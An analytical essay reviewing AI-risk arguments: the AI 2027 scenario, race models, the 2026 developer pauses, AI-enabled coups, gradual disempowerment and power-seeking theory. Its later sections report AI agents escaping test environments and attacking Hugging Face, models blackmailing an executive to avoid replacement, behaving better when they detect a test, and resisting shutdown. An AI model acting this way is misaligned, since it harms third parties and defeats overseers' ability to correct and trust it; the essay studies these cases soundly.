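Several claims in *AI 2027* do not depend on its dates. Developers can write down how they want a model to behave, but they cannot look inside it to check whether training has produced that behaviour. When graders cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, training rewards both. As models become more capable, they become harder for people or weaker models to supervise. Companies and governments also gain by automating research before their rivals do, though this does not show that they have raced as the scenario describes.

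None of these claims affected the figure of 65%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that it grades benchmarks and revenue rigorously, while nobody can grade a claim that a model is safe until something goes wrong. That is mostly true, but the scenario includes at least one condition that outsiders may be able to check earlier. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which a supervisor can read. *AI 2027* predicts that developers will replace the words with long lists of numbers by about April 2027, because the numbers can carry more than 1,000 times as much information. It says that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason in English that mostly reflects their actual thinking, bad intentions will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic.

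A reader who judges the scenario only by its dates could therefore draw the wrong lesson. If superintelligence arrived in 2031, more than three years late, it would be just as dangerous if developers still had no way to check a model's goals. The warning would be mistaken if the company that built it had solved this problem, even if it arrived in December 2027 as predicted. The timing still matters for deciding what to do, because it determines how long researchers have to find a solution.

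### Scoring the scenario so far

| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partly right | AI agents do useful coding and seem to speed up research, but the largest claims are about 2027 |
| Date | Open | Most measures ran behind schedule, but the main milestones are not yet due |
| Mechanism | Open | AI appears to be accelerating research at one company, but no AI has followed Agent-4's path |
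| Consequence | Open | The scenario's main harms lie in the future |
| Remedy | None | The authors said in 2025 that the scenario was not a recommendation |

The authors have since recommended an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They now forecast only what happens without a deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies adopt the recommendation, a missed date in 2027 will not show that the forecast was wrong.

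If nobody slows AI development, the end of 2027 will be a fair test of the scenario, because at least one critic has published a rival forecast. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's blog post, predicts that by then AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened. METR's findings already count against the first prediction, although the sceptic could reply that people still direct the research.

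## Competition and concentrated power among AI developers

The companies in *AI 2027* race because each expects to gain by automating research before its rivals do. The argument for expecting such a race is older and doesn't depend on dates. If the first developer of a very powerful AI will gain far more than the second, a developer that takes months to work on safety may lose to one that doesn't. Each therefore takes fewer precautions than it would without rivals, and its promises to be careful weaken when a competitor gets close. Other warnings are that a few people might use advanced AI to take over a country, or that people in general might lose influence as institutions stop needing them. Events in 2026 were a fairly demanding test of the argument about racing, but there is still little evidence about these warnings on power.

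### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

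Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 0.9, that both know this, and that enmity is 0.5.

- If A takes every precaution, it scores 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth almost 0.7 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.5, so B cuts its safety.
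- A then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the undercutting continues until A reaches 0.6. B could still win by going just below 0.3, but that is worth no more to B than letting A win, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Team A wins with a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Both teams would have done better if A had won with full precautions, but neither could bring this about alone. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, A could have taken every precaution, while a lead of 0.05 would have meant a 90% chance of disaster.

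The paper's formulas also give the average risk when each team's capability is random. This table assumes that every capability between 0 and 2 is equally likely.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
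| Every team's capability | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Surprisingly, it also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind can see that cutting corners slightly would put it in front, while a team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether doing so would change the result.

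Some of these results reverse under other assumptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own.

### What happens when people play the game

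The percentages in the table are only illustrations, since nobody can measure enmity or put capability and safety on the same scale. The model also omits regulators and any accidents before the race ends. A commenter on LessWrong's *AI arms race* page pointed out that developers have some incentive to make AI safe so that it works in the real world.

Other researchers have changed the rules of the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), it takes many rounds, and the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted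 at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players were no more careful when the risk could reach 90% than when it could reach 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 players and found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it.

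This pattern fits the argument about racing, but it was found after the predictions failed, so it needs to be tested in a second experiment. The finding about opponents was fairly robust, but the one about falling behind was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer might harm millions of other people.

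### Does racing serve the racers?

In the race model, developers cut safety because a rival's success is bad for them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the usual view that this makes it rational to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If these arguments are right, a developer or country that understood its own interests would hold back as long as it expected others to do the same.

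The objection is reasonable, but it depends on what developers believe. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives an example of reasoning that could keep a worried company in the race. If its leaders see an 80% chance of a good outcome if they build the AI and a 60% chance if a rival does, they will expect stopping alone to lower the odds. Every company can reason this way at the same time, even though they can't all be the most careful.

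Competition might also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

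### Promises that gave way

Developers' own safety policies support the argument about racing. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

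Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's 2023 promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model, in which a team can take safety precautions only in proportion to its lead.

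In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and OpenAI made the same commitment. According to Mowshowitz, both companies have given evaluators some access, but less than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Those secrets are valuable because the companies compete.

### The pauses of 2026

Against this, both companies stopped or delayed some of their most valuable work in the second half of 2026.

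| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models, for two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had got round safeguards to reach the internet |
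| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do |
| November | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported OpenAI's August pause. By the middle of that month, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the leading companies seemed to be slowing down together, like race cars behind a safety car, although no formal agreement obliged them to. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) compared OpenAI's September pause with Anthropic's delay.

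These events refute the strongest version of the argument, that no developer ever slows down before its rivals do. But three of the five decisions followed incidents. In the race model, a disaster happens only after somebody has won, whereas real developers can have accidents before then. A company whose model breaks into other people's computers may face lawsuits, new laws and worried customers. Even a selfish company would stop to fix that, so such pauses are weak evidence that developers will guard against dangers that have not yet harmed them. The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product after a failed test, before the public version could do any damage.

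Anthropic's November delay is the best counterexample. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. He wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and more time to improve its alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend). Yet in September he had argued for slowing down partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to them. So Anthropic may have been responding partly to a rival's accident.

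The company was also in a good position to wait. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the wait used up about half of it. In the race model, a leader gives up some of its lead for safety, and the players in the experiment were more careful when they were ahead. A long pause by a company in third or fourth place, with no accident to explain it, would be much harder to reconcile with the argument.

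Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of training and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Someone replied that faking such a public pause would probably produce a whistleblower. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, but dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work. UA.News' Chinese edition adds that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. Other good news that day may explain the rise, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company.

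January will provide a further test of the argument about racing. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. If it resumes on time without showing that it has met its higher standard, or does so because a rival has overtaken it, the argument will look stronger.

### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections to the statement, including that the signatories were naive about China and were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves.

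If the race model is right, the last objection misses the point, because each team in the worked example would welcome a rule that forced both to be safe but would lose by obeying it alone. Amodei, for example, wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build its successor, while Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report for this gap. Competition probably explains much of it, though perhaps not all, since Amodei presents the shorter wait as an experiment that could be extended.

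OpenAI has made a similar case. On 30 November it proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people and requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they cross each new capability threshold. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the race model, such information about capability usually makes a race more dangerous. But developers can't agree on limits without a way to check them, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that secrecy can prevent such agreements.

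By early December 2026, all of this was still voluntary. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. UA.News notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A private agreement between competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Even an American law would not bind Chinese developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, that this is much harder between countries, and that a race makes the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety.

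Critics also question the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning set the pace. Others suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that burden its competitors. A Semafor editor quoted by UA.News suggests that slower progress would help the leading companies financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. If so, they would give up less by supporting a slowdown than it seems. Even if the companies are self-interested, the rules could still be good. Some politicians think the proposals are too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence.

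### How a few people could seize power

A dictator needs thousands of people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to carry out orders, which makes a coup difficult and often stops one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle:

1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at tasks that matter for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems.
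2. It can then replace the people whose refusal would have stopped a coup.
3. A small group gains control of such AI. Its leaders might make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, someone might build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few officials might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.
4. The group uses the AI to take over.

Davidson and his colleagues think that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that established democracies are also at risk. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three ways a coup could happen. Plotters might turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group might build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

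One objection is that software alone cannot occupy a capital. An army would first have to hand over much of its equipment and command to AI, which would take years and be hard to hide. This is a good objection to the scenario of a sudden military coup, but a weaker one to the scenario in which an elected leader seizes power, because that leader already commands the army and the police. Another objection is that several developers may have equally strong AI, so a government could use one company's system to defend itself against another's. The danger therefore depends on how far the leading developer gets ahead of the others.

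A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an AI used in a coup could take power for itself if it had its own goals, because the plotters would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. That danger might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would put everyone at greater risk.

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. Relying on several providers conflicts with the race model, in which merging teams usually reduces the danger. OpenAI also says in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A government that ended the race by merging the developers would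 need to oversee the remaining developer much more strictly.

Exclusive access is the easiest of the three risk factors to observe. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which two major security standards rely on. Its staff therefore had a tool with obvious security uses that outsiders lacked. But Anthropic announced the result, and a developer may have good safety reasons for holding a model back. It would be more worrying if a company kept its strongest models to itself for longer and longer while fewer people, inside or outside, could see how it used them. Evidence against the argument would include audits that reliably find loyalties that testers have deliberately hidden in models, and military AI that refuses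 illegal orders even from top leaders.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose power without anyone planning it. Companies listen to people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI improves, each institution saves money or gains an advantage by using it in place of people. Institutions that keep relying on people fall behind, so even leaders who dislike the trend follow it. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any openly hostile AI.

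*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The resulting turmoil might interrupt it. For instance, companies that stopped paying workers could run short of customers, and voters who lost their jobs could elect a government that taxed or restricted AI. As with World3, the forecaster may have left out a feedback loop that pushes the other way, though this one depends on voters and consumers acting before they lose their influence.

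Countries that depend on oil revenue give a rough idea of what to expect. Their governments need little tax from ordinary people, and many of them are autocracies. Norway stayed democratic, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This evidence suggests the danger is real but not inevitable, and greater where institutions are weak.

Early signs of disempowerment would include wages making up a falling share of national income, workers providing a falling share of government revenue, and failed attempts to take decisions back from AI systems. So far politics is moving in the other direction. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, observes that business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. Less reassuringly, Lotz also reports that some Anthropic employees have come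 to expect that people will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei rejects the idea that people should give up their free will to AI.

### Scoring the arguments

The marks in this table apply to the argument that racing makes developers careless.

| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Open | AI has become very powerful, but no developer has built a system that gives it a decisive advantage |
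| Date | None | The argument gives no date |
| Mechanism | Partly right | Competition weakened some safety promises, but developers also slowed down before their rivals did |
| Consequence | Open | Careless development has led to incidents but not to a disaster |
| Remedy | Open | No law or binding agreement yet sets the pace for all leading developers |

Both arguments about power are marked "none" for date and "open" for the other four. They are also harder to test than the argument about racing. A developer's broken promise is public and happens well before any disaster, but a secret loyalty is meant to stay hidden until someone uses it, and people who gradually lose influence may not notice until they try to use it.

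## Loss of control over AI systems

One warning is that AI systems could take power without anyone asking them to. It is older than the warnings about AI-enabled coups, which require human plotters, and about people gradually losing influence, which happens only if managers and officials keep replacing them with machines. The argument is that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off. Writers developed this argument over half a century, mostly without forecasting when it would happen. Since 2025 researchers have tested parts of it on working systems, and in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to.

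### From Wiener to Bostrom

Besides warning about job losses, Norbert Wiener warned that people could lose control of machines that learn. In his 1960 *Science* article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", he argued that such a machine could find strategies its programmers had not foreseen and act on them too fast for anyone to step in. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. He liked to illustrate the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

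Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, replied in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will and does only what people have instructed it to do. This described programs with hand-written rules well. Developers of today's AI instead train a large network and cannot look inside it to check its goals, so a machine with no will could still pursue something nobody intended.

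The statistician I. J. Good added self-improvement to the argument in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one in turn, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his reasoning about self-improvement does not depend on it.

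In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a very intelligent chess computer whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would help it win, so it would try to get more. It could not win while switched off, so it would protect itself. It would also resist any change to its goal, because a machine with a different goal would win fewer games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good goals. He also argued that very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones. Geoffrey Hinton made the same point in 2023, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Putin by neváhal. Nobelista varuje před "docela děsivými" riziky umělé inteligence*. He said a robot that chose its own subgoals might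 decide to gain power, get more energy for its chips or make many copies of itself.

The argument has five premises:

1. Developers will build AI systems that make and carry out plans better than people do.
2. Developers will not be able to ensure that these systems have exactly the intended goals.
3. The same means, such as money, computing power, copies of oneself and freedom from interference, help with many different goals.
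4. A system with an unintended goal will therefore tend to gain those means and resist correction.
5. If such systems are capable enough, people will not be able to regain control.

None of the premises requires an AI system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

### Could and probably would

Armstrong and colleagues found two claims in Omohundro's paper. The weak claim is that an AI system could come to behave this way. The strong claim is that systems of most designs very probably would. They think Omohundro supports the weak claim well, because every step his chess computer takes helps it to win, and nothing has to malfunction. The strong claim needs further assumptions, which he did not defend:

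- AI systems will come to act on one consistent ranking of outcomes. Omohundro expected this because a rival can trap anyone with inconsistent preferences in a series of losing trades. But people have inconsistent preferences and rarely lose money that way again and again. A system might even avoid becoming so single-minded, in case it lost something it valued.
- They will pursue useful means ruthlessly. A system that rents more computers with its owner's permission has gained resources without harming anyone.
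- They will have different motives from many people. Plenty of people turn down powerful jobs, and some have avoided learning for religious reasons. If an AI system can have any motive that a person can have, some systems should be equally unambitious.

The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. People tire, age and spend years learning a skill, so gaining more power often takes more time and effort than it is worth to them. An AI system that could copy itself would need much less of both. But some people who want more money wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, which shows that an intelligent agent can choose not to use a means that would help it reach its goal.

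Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that Omohundro's paper works better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also consider it useful as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves. A developer can use it to explain where a real system differs from the model and whether the difference makes the system safer.

The weak claim justifies testing AI systems before people rely on them, but it doesn't justify the certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises their reasoning. Training "grows" a network instead of designing it, so engineers cannot inspect its plans, and the goals set in training may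 not last once a system can rewrite itself. Both points make it harder to rule out dangerous goals, but they don't show that every system will have them.

### What Turner's theorem proves

In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues stated the third premise mathematically in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". They studied an agent in a fully known world of separate states, like the squares on a board. A reward function gives each state a value, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that collects the most reward over time.

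Suppose an AI agent must end up in one of four states and stay there forever. One of these states is shutdown, and the agent can reach the other three only by avoiding it. If the agent cares mainly about the long run, its best choice is to head for the end state with the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for the other 18 reward functions, three-quarters of the total, even though none of them gives any special value to survival. With 99 end states besides shutdown, avoiding it would be optimal for 99% of reward functions.

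The general theorem applies when one choice leaves the agent with all the options that another choice would, or exact equivalents, and possibly more. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of arranging them among the states favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Turner and his colleagues use "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so most reward functions favour gaining or keeping it.

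This is a real proof of part of the argument, but it does not carry over directly to a trained AI system, for several reasons:

- Training seldom produces an optimal policy. It strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations that came up, and the off switch may never have been one of them.
- Reward shapes a network during training, but the finished network does not necessarily aim at reward.
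- A count of possible goals does not give the probability of any of them. Most arrangements of letters are nonsense, yet most books make sense because somebody chose the letters. Developers also choose what to reward, though with less control than an author has over a book.
- The agent in the theorem is alone in its world. Keeping options open there takes nothing away from anyone.

Turner has since warned against treating the theorem as evidence about trained networks. In 2022 he and Prasad Tadepalli extended it to many agents that do not choose optimally. The extension assumes that small changes to an agent's settings can redirect it towards almost any outcome, and no one has yet shown that training works this way.

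### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the most careful attempt to estimate the probability of this danger. Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time, considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. He divided the argument that they will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

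| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
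| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. The first two premises look much likelier today than they did in 2021, since AI agents now plan, write software and break into computer systems. If both were certain and the other four numbers stayed the same, the total would be

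0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099,

or about 10%. So the estimate can double without any new evidence about whether AI systems seek power.

Small differences of opinion about each premise also compound. Giving each of the six a probability of 90% yields a total of 53%, while giving each 50% yields less than 2%. Carlsmith acknowledges that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. But catastrophe could also come by a route that skips one of his steps, which makes his total a lower bound. He has more general doubts too, because his story is very specific and such stories are usually wrong, and because most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

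The exercise is useful because it shows where people disagree. A critic who accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth expects AI systems to do enormous damage that people eventually contain, and so should support many of the same precautions as Carlsmith.

### Experiments with a conflict of goals

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study that gave each of 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and the role of email assistant at an invented company. Each model then learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair, and that the company's goals had changed or the executive planned to replace the model.

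Many models responded with blackmail. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and several other leading models did so in about 80%. Some models behaved harmfully when faced with a goal conflict or a threat of replacement alone, and they hardly ever did so when faced with neither. Telling them not to do harm reduced the blackmail but did not end it. These results fit premise 4 better than anything researchers had observed before.

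The percentages do not measure how often AI systems would do this in actual workplaces. The researchers had left the models few good alternatives and made the compromising emails easy to find, and they said that they knew of no such case outside a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the events were real, but in only 7% of those in which it stated that they were a test. This difference is a problem for safety testing, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

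Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research in "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025). They compared it with the attempts of the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was making sentences, until his own trainer studied the recordings and found that Nim was mostly copying his teachers. Summerfield and his colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming AI:

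- Researchers rely on striking anecdotes.
- They often leave out control conditions.
- They have no clear theory of what would count as scheming.
- They describe a model's output in words such as "wants" and "pretends", which assume what they are supposed to prove.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some OpenAI models interfered with a program that was about to shut them down in the middle of a task. Two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with clearer instructions that gave the shutdown priority, and the models complied. The apparent self-preservation seems to have been confusion about which instruction came first. Palisade later reported that a few models still resisted when the instructions were clear.

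Anthropic's study holds up fairly well against the criticism because it compared runs with and without a conflict of goals. But a model trained on thousands of thrillers might blackmail an executive because such stories usually go that way. An experiment with an invented company cannot easily show whether the model is planning or following a familiar plot.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. The test was not designed to see whether the agents would misbehave, and they were supposed to be working in isolation. METR investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI reported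 that it only discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. This might seem to confirm the predicted outcome but not the predicted cause. People did lose control of AI systems, but the reason was closer to concern about a test score than to ambition.

The incident does not confirm the predicted harm, though, because the warning is about a permanent loss of control and OpenAI contained its agents. Carlsmith's fourth premise alone requires more than $1 trillion of damage.

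The mechanism is also close to the original argument. Omohundro's chess computer seeks power only in order to win. Similarly, an agent that has to score well benefits from knowing how the scoring works, and from getting into someone else's computers if the information is there. These agents sought power in the sense of gaining resources, access or freedom from correction as a means to some other goal. But METR's explanation does not involve the agents trying to survive the test or keep any power after it, and the gravest versions of the warning depend on lasting goals.

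A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had set its agents to attack computers, and they may just have kept doing so. If the attack was a habit, agents with that training should also break into systems that are of no use to them, and bookkeeping agents should not break into anything. If it was instead a means to an end, bookkeeping agents might also break into systems whenever access would improve their results. Researchers could test this in a properly closed environment.

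If most of the agents ran on the same model and read one another's messages, their choices were not independent, so the 700 attackers do not count as 700 separate confirmations. For the same reason, the roughly 500 agents that did not join do not show that power-seeking is rare.

The incident is strongest as evidence about oversight. Hundreds of agents coordinated for days without their developer noticing, and the victim announced the attack before the developer traced it. A sceptic can fairly reply that this was an error in setting up one test, and that companies fix such errors. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work that summer.

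### Hinton's 10%

On 9 September 2026, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. Claims by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, prompted the question. Hinton said 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. In the same interview, he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less.

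Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that the number has no basis in science or research, and that it isn't scientific just because a scientist said it. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report, also gives Hinton's reply that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that the danger is real. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. Hinton called such estimates a "wild guess" on CNN, according to International Business Times. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, also calls them gut feelings.

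Huang is right about the number, because Hinton has no comparable cases or model from which to calculate it. Hinton's figures are also hard to reconcile. In an interview reported in October, he gave a 10 to 20% chance of extinction over the next few decades. A steady risk of 10% per decade would come to 27% over three decades, so the two estimates agree only if most of the danger falls in the first ten years. It is also hard to see how he can rule out 1% if nobody can estimate the risk.

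Other experts give similar figures, but their agreement adds little evidence because they know one another's arguments and numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. International Business Times attributes an estimate of 10 to 25% to Dario Amodei, but for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which people might survive. *Newsnight*'s question to Hinton already included the 10% figure, although he had given about the same figure himself in 2023.

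The case for precautions depends less on the exact number than Huang implies. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Either would justify a great deal of caution. A reader who trusts neither number still has to decide whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million, and Hinton's figure can't settle that, so the reader has to rely on the argument and the tests.

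### Hinton's "Chernobyl"

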